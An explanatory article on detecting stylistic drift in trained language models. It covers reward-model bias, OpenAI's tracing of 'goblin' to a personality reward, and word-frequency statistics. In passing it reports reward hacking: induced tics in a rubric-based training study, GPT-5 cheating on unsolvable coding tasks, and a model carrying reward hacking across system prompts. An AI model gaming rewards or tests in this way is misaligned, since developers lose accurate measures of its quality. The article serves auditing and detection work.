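# Detecting stylistic drift in language models by comparing their word use with a reference model

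## Why a model's style drifts in training and what reviewers look for

Stylistic drift is a gradual change during training in how a language model writes, measured against an earlier version of the same model, called the reference model. The model may start to overuse a word, open with a stock line, or use a table where a sentence would do. To detect drift, developers compare the two models' writing and look for words, phrases and formats that have become more common without good reason. They need this comparison because the scores they watch during training can look good while a habit spreads, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes for creature metaphors.

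*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A high count alone doesn't show that an expression is a tic, since a technical term often needs repeating and reassurance may suit someone who has just disclosed something painful. Reviewers have to compare the count with that in text written for a similar purpose and audience. The paper's list of things to look for covers overused words such as "delve", repeated openings and offers of further help, formulaic contrasts, routine praise of the question, generic empathy, repeated passages, and headings or caveats that add length without information. For each one, the reviewer also has to judge whether the pattern serves a purpose in that particular answer.

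### From base model to chat model

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It can continue a document but has not been trained to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better.

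In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Each response is called a rollout, and the model in training is called the policy. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or from a model of human taste. In *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment.

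Current recipes chain many such stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Amazon, with a fine-tuning stage on nine million examples followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of agent work and human preferences. They put the preference stage last because its reward is the easiest to game.

The choice of reference model matters when a model goes through many training stages. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses "reference model" to mean the strong general model from the previous training stage. Comparing against that model shows only what the latest stage changed. A tic that arose three stages earlier is in both models, so detecting it requires a comparison with an older checkpoint or the base model.

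### What a reward model adds

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the usual design, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if the first is one point higher, it is about 73%. The scores approximate the preferences people recorded, which only approximate what people want.

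Small biases in the preference data can grow at this step. In open preference datasets, the longer response is preferred 56–63% of the time, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and reward models trained on such data turn that mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers used jargon, annotators had picked that answer 54.4% of the time. But on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models favoured jargon much more than people did and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

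Some of what looks like amplification is ordinary human taste. For lists and other structure, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher in 89.5% of test pairs. But people who judged the same test pairs mostly agreed with the reward models.

Reward models are also sensitive to the style of familiar model families, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that this can push training towards familiar phrasing instead of better answers.

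### How a harmless phrase becomes a tic

In a hypothetical case, a model ends 2% of its answers with "I hope this clears things up", and the reward model scores answers with that line 0.1 points higher than identical answers without it. In each training round, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. When an answer with the line scores slightly above the group's average, the update raises the probability of everything in that answer, including the line, because the score applies to the whole answer.

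Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the closing line by 1.05. After ten updates, the line ends about 3% of answers, too few for a reader to notice. It ends 19% after 50 updates, 73% after 100, and 97% after 150. The reward model's preference for the line stayed the same strength throughout, but each update acted on answers that already contained the line more often.

Meanwhile, average reward rises. The answers may be getting better, but the line alone has added almost 0.1, and the reward curve doesn't separate the two effects. Testing on new prompts doesn't separate them either, because the same reward model scores the answers with the same bias. Lambert's *Lecture 9* uses this point to distinguish over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones, while an over-optimized model has improved at the proxy, even on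 new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what people want. Gaining reward through a flaw in the proxy, instead of by doing what the designers intended, is called reward hacking.

Win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, can mislead in the same way if the judges prefer the style that training rewarded. Lambert gives Llama 4 Maverick as an example. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, and it took second place with long, eager, emoji-filled replies. When the version Meta had released was later ranked, it placed far lower.

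In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced tics. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on health questions. An LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a response shows a given property) scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer had a closing phrase like "feel free". The phrase's prevalence among top-scoring answers (the share containing it at least once) first reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The training reward kept climbing while the rubric score without the bonus stalled or fell.

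On HealthBench, the benchmark that also supplied the training questions, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model with the tic scored 44.4, and a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training would have seen an improvement.

A bonus of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 is far larger than the slight extra score a reward model gives a favored phrase, so we shouldn't expect such a fast takeover in ordinary training. With a bonus of 0.3, the takeover started later and took longer, from step 139 to step 168. Two of the eight combinations of task and bonus produced no tic at all, probably because the model wrote the rewarded pattern so rarely that there was little to reinforce. Habits that already tended to accompany good answers took hold first. A warm conversational closing did so around step 68, while self-praise, which accompanied weaker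 answers early in training, did so only around step 460.

Models also develop tics that nobody deliberately trained into them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest model came to open nearly every response with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or a similar phrase. Many of those responses were truthful, so a check for honesty alone would not have flagged them.

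### Holding the policy near its reference model

Developers usually limit drift with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. During training, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the reference model and uses it to assign probabilities to each rollout. The more the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely write, the more the penalty reduces the reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that a response's final probability is its probability under the reference model, scaled up or down according to its reward, and that a heavier penalty weakens this scaling.

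For the invented closing line, a penalty weight of 0.05 (the value in open-instruct, an open training library) would limit the growth in its odds to about sevenfold. The line would settle near 13% of answers instead of heading for 100%, but that is still more than six times its starting rate. Because the penalty is a single total, a developer who monitors it can tell that the model has changed but not which words changed.

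Many developers have dropped the penalty anyway. Lambert writes that current recipes use a small fixed penalty, or none in the case of many reasoning models. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to its starting point. But a model can stay close overall and still pick up a favourite phrase, because that is only a small change.

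### More rollouts than anyone can read

A training run produces too much text for reviewers to catch drift by reading all of it. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of tool use, each training step generates five attempts at each of 256 prompts, which makes 1,280 rollouts a step and 640,000 over a modest run of 500 steps. A person working full time would need more than five years to read them at one minute each. Wang and colleagues call dense human feedback across a whole run infeasible, and they checked their own automatic scores by hand at 24 sampled steps. Rollouts may also be unavailable for later inspection. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), standard practice is to discard them after the round of updates that used them.

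So reviewers have to choose which responses to read, and they usually choose those with the highest reward. If the reward has a flaw, responses that exploit it should be among them. walkinglabs' *Extended Practice*, part of an open course on reinforcement learning, tells students to spot-check the samples with the highest reward, the largest growth in length and the most repeated phrases.

Reading 200 samples at two minutes each takes most of a working day, and that covers only one checkpoint of one run. Someone who reads only that checkpoint can also miss a change in style. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" reads well on its own, and looks odd only beside a hundred others that end the same way and earlier answers that didn't. Wang and colleagues therefore advise auditors to look beyond the latest high-scoring outputs by picking a suspect phrase, measuring how common it is at widely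 spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely where it starts to increase.

The same experiments suggest what spot checks miss. One automated monitor had a language model read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, with no way to compare one step with another. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs that contained a tic, including the "feel free" run. An agent that could move between early and late checkpoints and count phrases found the tic in all six. A person might do better than the language model on the same 48 samples, but would also have nothing to compare them with.

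People judge stylistic habits reliably once they know what to look for. Five of the paper's authors labelled 120 responses as showing a given habit strongly, weakly or not at all, without knowing which point in training each came from. All five agreed on 85 responses, and at least three agreed on every one. But they were working from a definition of the habit, which a reviewer of a new model doesn't have.

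A reviewer who has only an impression also has trouble persuading others. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT much more flattering, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched the update. It began rolling the update back three days later and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision. According to the newsletter Interconnects, such a release goes through hundreds of checks, so it is unsurprising that a vague concern didn't stop it. A measurement such as "the new model praises the user's question six times as often" (an invented figure) would have been harder to dismiss.

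### What automated comparison can offer

Model diffing is the automatic search for systematic differences between two models. Counting methods list the words and phrases that are much more common in the tuned model's outputs than in the reference model's. Probability methods run both models over the same text and mark the tokens to which the tuned model gives a far higher probability. Description methods use a language model to read samples from both and describe the differences in sentences that someone can check on new outputs. Grouping methods put similar outputs together and pick out the groups that come mostly from one model.

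Claims about such tools often confuse two questions that need different tests. The first is whether the tool can find a habit without being told what to look for. A researcher can test this by planting a habit in a model and checking whether it appears in the tool's report. The second is whether the tool helps people find more in the same number of hours of reading. Testing this requires comparing what they find with and without the tool.

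A tool can fail to identify a tic and still save a reviewer reading time. A list of 50 words that have become more frequent, 45 of them harmless, doesn't identify a tic, but a person can go through it in ten minutes and then know which samples to open. A tool that names the planted habit but buries it among hundreds of false leads may save no reading. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports a promising intermediate result, in which its grouping method surfaced several ways GPT-5 cheated on unsolvable coding tasks that had earlier taken a manual review of full transcripts to find. However, the people running that test already knew the cheating was there, while a reviewer of a new checkpoint has no list of known problems to check the groups against.

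## How OpenAI traced the word "goblin" to one reward signal

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its answers for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, OpenAI reported in April 2026.

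Until then, progress had come from people complaining and naming the two words. The count then put a number on their impression, whereas the uneasy testers of the GPT-4o update had no such measurement. Still, OpenAI didn't act on it. Use had risen by 175%, to 2.75 times its earlier level, but the resulting prevalence didn't look especially alarming to staff, and one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm.

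The comparison was also rough. It set ChatGPT's traffic after the launch against the traffic before it, so any change in what users asked about affected the figures along with the change of model. The older traffic also contained some of these words. For Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a language blogger searched old chats and found "gremlin" in a November 2024 conversation with GPT-4o and "goblin" in one from March 2025. One person's history can't show how common the words were across ChatGPT, but it suggests that GPT-5.1 strengthened an existing habit.

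### The breakdown by personality

Creature words returned with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, more often than before, and people again noticed first. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing "goblin" in more than half of all conversations, and three times within four messages in one of them ("this stuff turns into legal goblins fast"). One reply suggested that the word was a watermark. Another suggested that the model had learned to use metaphors such as "gremlins in the machine" often because they convey a lot of meaning in a few words, but users had no way to test either idea.

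OpenAI could split ChatGPT's traffic by the personality that users picked. Each personality had its own system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation). In the prompt for "Nerdy", OpenAI instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

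Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 for Nerdy and 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 for everything else. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as the average response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The same ratio limits how common goblins can have been elsewhere. If OpenAI counted responses containing the word, at most about 1.3% of other responses could have contained it, even if every Nerdy response did. The real share was presumably much lower. A reviewer who read 50 ordinary answers would most likely have found one goblin at most. These figures pool all of ChatGPT's models, so GPT-5.4 alone may have used the word more often. A simple count therefore advanced the investigation in a way that reading a random sample of chats probably would not have.

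The breakdown showed where the word "goblin" appeared but did not explain why. OpenAI reasonably argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly across settings. But the Nerdy prompt alone might have led the model to use whimsical metaphors, even without training, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. Because the word had become more common from one release to the next, staff suspected that something in the training for personalities was amplifying it.

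### Comparing rewards on the same task

To test this suspicion, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to go through rollouts from reinforcement learning. They compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't.

The simplest comparison starts with one task and all the rollouts the model produced for it. A program separates the rollouts that contain creature words from those that don't. For one reward signal, it then subtracts the average score of the rollouts without creature words from the average score of those with them. A positive difference, which OpenAI calls uplift, means that the signal gave higher scores on average to the rollouts with creature words. Averaging the differences over the tasks in a dataset gives one figure for that dataset, and repeating the procedure for each reward signal shows which of them could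 be encouraging the model to use creature words.

The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers within the same task matters because some tasks tend to produce both creature words and high scores. In an invented example, every explanation written for a child scores 0.8 and every lease summary scores 0.4, whatever words they contain. Four of eight explanations mention a goblin, and so does one of eight lease summaries. If a researcher pools all 16 answers, the five with goblins average 0.72 and the eleven without average 0.55, so mentioning a goblin appears to raise the score, even though it makes no difference within either task.

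Two answers to the same task can still differ in more than one word. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A researcher could test whether the reward favoured the word itself by changing "little goblin" to "little problem", leaving the rest of the answer alone, and scoring it again. OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The distinction hardly matters for explaining how the word spread, because an update reinforces the whole answer. It matters more for fixing the problem, because if the reward favoured whimsy in general, removing only the goblins would probably lead to some other whimsical word.

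The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. OpenAI also published no matching figures for its other reward signals. The audit must have covered at least 21 datasets, the smallest number that can give a share that rounds to 76.2% (16 of 21). With exactly 21 independent datasets and a reward that had no preference either way, a result favouring creatures at least this strongly would occur about 1.3% of the time. Someone who checks dozens of reward signals should expect an occasional result like this by chance. The finding is convincing mainly because it occurred in the one signal that staff already had reason to suspect, when a chance result could have occurred in any of them.

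Codex made this advance, but people had supplied the two words to search for and a reason to look at personality training.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

A third of the uses of "goblin" came from outside the Nerdy setting, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI went back over the training run and tracked how often the creature words appeared in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates had risen by nearly the same proportion.

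Equal relative growth can be easy to overlook. If "goblin" goes from appearing in 1% of Nerdy samples to 4%, and from 0.01% of ordinary samples to 0.04%, both rates have quadrupled, but a person reading the ordinary samples would not notice. This explains how the habit could spread everywhere and still be concentrated in one setting.

OpenAI concluded that the style had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. The parallel rise is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because creature words elsewhere in the training data could have raised both rates. A cleaner test would be to train the same checkpoint with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing this.

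Experiments by other researchers make transfer plausible. In one from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had learned reward hacking under one system prompt did it in 78% of tests under that prompt and in an average of 27% under others. A reward can also change text that it doesn't score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model to write stories, using a reward model that scored only the finished story. The share of the model's preliminary reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, still grew from 1% to 59%. By the end of training, almost all of the stories contained "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Reading ten stories would have been enough to notice this, but goblins were harder to spot because they remained rare in most of ChatGPT.

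OpenAI describes a second route, through the data for supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's own rollouts as training examples. If the reward has already made the word "goblin" more common in those rollouts, some of the examples will contain it, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to use it. The model's next rollouts then contain the word more often, and they may become training examples too. Once the habit is in the examples, it persists even if developers remove the reward.

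The loop also makes the choice of reference model matter more. Suppose goblins initially appear in 1 of every 10,000 responses, the reward doubles this rate in each generation, and fine-tuning passes the whole increase to the next model. After three generations, the rate is 8 in 10,000. Comparing the latest model with the previous release would show only a doubling, while comparing it with the original model would show an eightfold rise.

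OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It doesn't say how many, or what happens when a model trains without them, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came through this loop and how much came directly from the reward. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

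### Raccoons, pigeons and a false alarm over frogs

Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. The November check had covered only two named words, so it could not have found these. Ace Linguist had seen raccoons in ChatGPT's answers (notably "raccoons in a trenchcoat") but never trolls, ogres or pigeons, so even an observant regular user could miss part of the pattern.

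Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, although it had looked like part of the same family of words. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a program sorted the uses. Either way, sorting them required reading the surrounding sentences to tell a frog in a biology answer from one used as a metaphor for a software bug.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that looked a lot more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A person saw the joke at once, but a word count would have missed it because the drawing contained no creature word.

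### The fixes and the models that followed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The earlier figures suggest that mentions across ChatGPT would fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users began to get the same kind of answers as everyone else. Eliminating the remaining third required changes in training, so OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

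These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. The instruction, quoted by Willison (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and allows exceptions where they are clearly relevant. It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

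An instruction like this suppresses the habit without changing the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want it to mention creatures again. Anyone measuring drift should therefore run both models without the product's instructions, or they may mistake the effect of a new instruction for an improvement in training.

When the instruction became public, outsiders tried to reproduce the habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an hour of small tests on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten runs of each question. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, while GPT-5.5, the model known for the habit, never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure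 produced one goblin in ten answers from both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and none from the later models.

The post's author took these results as evidence against a training artefact, but OpenAI's explanation soon suggested that the habit was one. The tests mostly prompted the model to discuss goblins as creatures, while its habit was to use them as metaphors when explaining something else. Ten answers were also too few to reliably reveal a rare habit. One that affects one answer in a hundred will be absent from a batch of ten about 90% of the time. The company behind Chatbot Arena had far more text to search and found the pattern in its own traffic.

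OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5. The best evidence on later models comes from a marketing company's study, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), which compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics. Druck dates the overuse of "goblin" to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5 and finds that other habits have since replaced it. GPT-6 Astra overuses about 3,700 words, phrases and patterns relative to human writers, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Only 45% of the habits found across the two models are common to both. Articles are a poor place to look for "goblin", however, because the word seems to appear more often in casual conversation. Ace Linguist, who addresses Codex in an authoritative tone, has never seen it use the word. In chat, users are still the ones reporting odd habits, most recently unexpected swearing, the subject of TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping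 a lot more f-bombs lately*.

### What a routine word count could have caught earlier

If OpenAI had used a program to count every word in each new model's answers and list those that had become more common, "goblin" would have been on the list in November 2025 without a tip from a researcher. "Raccoon" might have been there too, months before anyone thought to search for it.

But "goblin" might not have been near the top of the list. Druck finds that GPT-5.6 Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, while Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. If ordinary phrases can differ that much between neighbouring models, a word that has become 2.75 times as common is unremarkable. A person would have had to read down the list and find it odd that a chatbot was talking about goblins at all.

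Without the base rate, it is hard to judge how much concern the increase warranted. A rise of 175% could take a word from 1 in 100,000 responses to fewer than 3 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to nearly 3 in 100, and many users would notice only the second. For one book-review prompt, *PosteriorBench* (2026) estimates the chance that a language model's response contains "goblin" at about 1.1 in 10,000. That isn't ChatGPT's rate, but if ChatGPT had started there, a test set of 10,000 responses would have gone from about one goblin to about three, too few to distinguish the increase from chance. OpenAI's production traffic is large enough to make that distinction even for very rare words.

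Splitting the November count by personality would probably have helped more than counting extra words. If the Nerdy personality already accounted for most uses of "goblin" then, staff would have had their main clue about four months sooner. This is a guess, because OpenAI has published no breakdown for November. It also hasn't said when GPT-5.5's training began, so even a clue four months earlier might have come too late to prevent the overuse in that model.

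The best time to detect the change was before release. OpenAI reconstructed the rise in creature words from samples taken during training. Counting the same words while training was under way would have shown "goblin" becoming more common under the Nerdy prompt before any user saw it. A program could then have run the same-task comparison on each word that was becoming more common and reported which reward signals favoured it. A finding that the Nerdy reward scores a word higher would give developers something to fix, which they wouldn't get from a 175% rise alone. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour but doesn't describe how they work.

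Even with that report, someone would have had to decide whether a few more uses of "goblin" were a problem. A reward for playful writing is supposed to make playful words more common, so the report would also have listed many words whose increase OpenAI wanted. Staff in November had an accurate count and reasonably took the rise in "goblin" for one of the intended increases.

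## Counting words and phrases that have become more common

To find overused words without a tip like the one about "goblin", a reviewer picks prompts and has the tuned model and the reference model answer each one under the same settings. A program splits the answers into words and n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words), counts each one in both models' answers, and ranks them by how much their use has changed. The reviewer then reads the list and looks at example passages for any entry that seems odd.

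### Collecting comparable samples

Both models should answer the same prompts, because a text's subject determines many of its words. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) lists the most characteristic word pairs for several models in a collection of 145,090 texts. For GLM-4-32B, these are effusive phrases such as "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply". For gpt-oss-20b, they include "merkle root" and "zk snark", cryptography terms that partly reflect the subjects of the texts. OpenAI's before-and-after count of "goblin" in ChatGPT traffic also compared responses to different prompts.

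Even with identical prompts, a word can stand out on only one kind of task. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) scored each word separately on two benchmarks and ranked it by the lower score, so words that stand out on only one benchmark rank lower.

Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also affects the counts. If a model gives "crucial" a probability of 60% and "important" 40% at some point in a sentence, it writes "crucial" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5, with no change in training. Researchers comparing two checkpoints of one model can use the same temperature for both, but Wu and colleagues warn that the same setting may not produce the same randomness in different companies' services. They also advise recording the exact model version and the time of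 collection. In September 2026 Xiaomi replaced a model with one less prone to repetition and kept the old name, so samples taken before and after the change would have come from different models.

Length is harder to match, because training often changes it. Suppose both models use "however" once every 500 words on average, but the reference model's answers are 200 words long and the tuned model's are 400. The word's prevalence would be about 33% for the reference model and 55% for the tuned model, even though both use it at the same rate.

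Counting uses per thousand words corrects for differences in answer length but misleads for phrases that occur once per answer. Suppose both models end every answer with "let me know", but the tuned model's answers are 400 words long and the reference model's are 200. The tuned model's rate is then 2.5 per thousand words against the reference model's 5, and the phrase seems to have become rarer. A reviewer should look at uses per answer, uses per thousand words, and the change in length.

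### Scoring the change

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed that the obvious ways to score words work badly. The paper looked for the words that best separated Republicans from Democrats in US Senate speeches on abortion, a debate familiar enough that a bad list would be easy to recognise. Subtracting one party's word counts from the other's ranked "the", "of" and "and" as Republican words, because Republicans had spoken more. Comparing each word's share of a party's total words removed that bias but still left common words at the top.

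Ratios had the opposite fault of favoring rare words. The odds of a Republican using some form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4. A minimum count is a popular remedy, but it tends to fill the list with words that barely exceed the minimum. Deleting very common words, known as stop words, is also popular, but in these speeches it would have removed "her", which clearly mattered.

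Monroe and colleagues recommend a score that takes account of how uncertain each estimate is. Take a word with y₁ uses among the tuned model's n₁ tokens and y₂ uses among the reference model's n₂. Its log-odds ratio is:

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Each fraction divides the uses of the word by the uses of all other words. A δ of 0 means both models have the same odds of using the word, and a δ of 0.69 means the tuned model's odds are double. The pseudo-count α is a small number added to the word's count, and α₀ is the sum of the pseudo-counts for the whole vocabulary. Without pseudo-counts, any word that only one model used would have an infinite ratio. The pseudo-counts define a Dirichlet prior, which is an assumption made before looking at the data about the proportions of words.

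The variance of δ is approximately:

σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

The variance of δ is large when either count is small. Dividing δ by σ, the square root of this variance, gives the z-score, which expresses the change in units of its sampling error.

Suppose each model has produced one million tokens and α is 1 for every word. The table gives invented counts for three words.

| Word | Tuned model | Reference model | Raw difference | Ratio with pseudo-counts | z-score |
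|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 51,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1.02 | 3.3 |
| kelp | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| tapestry | 80 | 20 | 60 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

For "tapestry", δ is about ln(81/21), or 1.35, and σ is √(1/81 + 1/21), or 0.245, which gives a z-score of 5.5. Ranking by raw difference would put "the" first, although few reviewers would care that a model uses it 2% more. Ranking by ratio would put "kelp" first because of four uses that could all come from one answer about seaweed. Ranking by z-score puts "tapestry" first, and it is the only one of the three words that a reviewer would want to look into.

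In the Senate speeches, the z-score ranked words about the baby and the medical procedure high for Republicans, and words about women and their rights high for Democrats. A few very common words still ranked too high, so Monroe and colleagues also tried pseudo-counts proportional to each word's general frequency, which gives "the" a very large one. This informative prior shrinks every score towards zero, and a larger prior shrinks them more. If the prior in the example is as large as each model's sample, the score for "the" falls from 3.3 to 2.3 and the score for "tapestry" from 5.5 to 4.2. In the Senate data, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" entered it.

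The result is still a long list with no natural place to stop.

### Testing 50,000 words at once

Monroe and colleagues mark scores beyond 1.96 in their charts, a conventional threshold that an unchanged word passes by chance about 5% of the time. A reviewer who tests 50,000 words this way could get up to 2,500 false alarms when comparing two identical models, about half of them apparent increases. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of words tested. Each word then has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, and the threshold rises to about 4.9. In the example, "tapestry" passes this higher threshold and "the" doesn't.

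However, "the" would score 6.6 and pass too if there were four times as much text in the same proportions. Large samples make trivial differences statistically significant, so a reviewer also needs to set a minimum change in frequency, such as a doubling.

Rare tics have the opposite problem, because even a large relative increase takes many responses to detect. If a word appears in one of every 10,000 of the reference model's responses (an invented base rate) and its prevalence rises by 175%, as the use of "goblin" did, it appears in 2.75 of every 10,000 of the tuned model's. With n responses from each model, the expected difference is 0.000175 and its standard error is about √(0.000375/n). The difference equals 4.9 standard errors when n is about 290,000. In samples of that size, the word would appear in about 29 of the reference model's responses and 80 of the tuned model's.

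Even then the test would miss the word about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. The reviewer needs about 400,000 responses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Someone who already suspects a particular word can use the ordinary threshold of 1.96. The expected difference reaches that threshold at about 47,000 responses, so a tip like the one from OpenAI's researcher cuts the sample needed to about a sixth.

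Using prompts that already elicit the word often reduces the number of responses needed by far more. If the word starts at 1 in 100 responses under some system prompt, the same proportional rise passes the strict threshold with about 2,900 responses. This is a good reason to sample each of a product's personalities separately, even though it means more tests.

Reviewers can also start with a lower threshold. Wu and colleagues advise finding candidates in one sample and testing them in another. If there are 50 candidates, the corrected threshold for the second sample is only about 3.3. A reviewer who plans to read the passages anyway may not need strict control of false alarms. With a threshold of 3, at most about 70 of 50,000 words will pass by chance, and a person can quickly dismiss most of them.

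### When one response repeats a word

All these calculations treat each use of a word as independent of the others, but in real text, uses of a word tend to cluster. Once a document has used "Bayesian" twice, for example, a third use becomes much more likely (*Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts*, 2026). In tests on three versions of standard news collections, a statistical model that allowed for this clustering predicted unseen word counts better every time than one that assumed independence.

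*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from British fiction. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times, or 56.7 times per million words, and female authors used it 169 times, or 20.2 per million. The standard chi-squared test, which treats every word as independent, gives a p-value below 0.0001, so the difference looks very unlikely to be due to chance. But all 408 uses by men came from a single book, and only five of the 409 texts contained the name. A bootstrap test, which treats each text as one unit, gives a p-value of 0.78.

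The log-odds z-score would fail here too, because the same figures give a score of about 11, more than twice the corrected threshold. Raising the threshold further wouldn't help much, because the size of the error differs from word to word and the ranking is also wrong. Lijffijt and colleagues recommend tests that compare frequencies text by text, including the t-test and the bootstrap.

A phrase can have a high count because a model got stuck repeating it. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a Czech collection of model-written text in which one four-word sequence reached 346 uses per million words, largely because some Gemini models handled Czech poorly and fell into loops. A reviewer should know about such loops, but shouldn't treat the repeated phrase as part of the model's usual style.

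The simplest way to keep a few repetitive responses from inflating a word's count is to count each response once, however often it contains the word. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) applies the same idea to short stretches of text of equal length, which also accounts for differences in response length. The drawback is that the count will not change if a model starts using a word five times per answer in the same answers as before.

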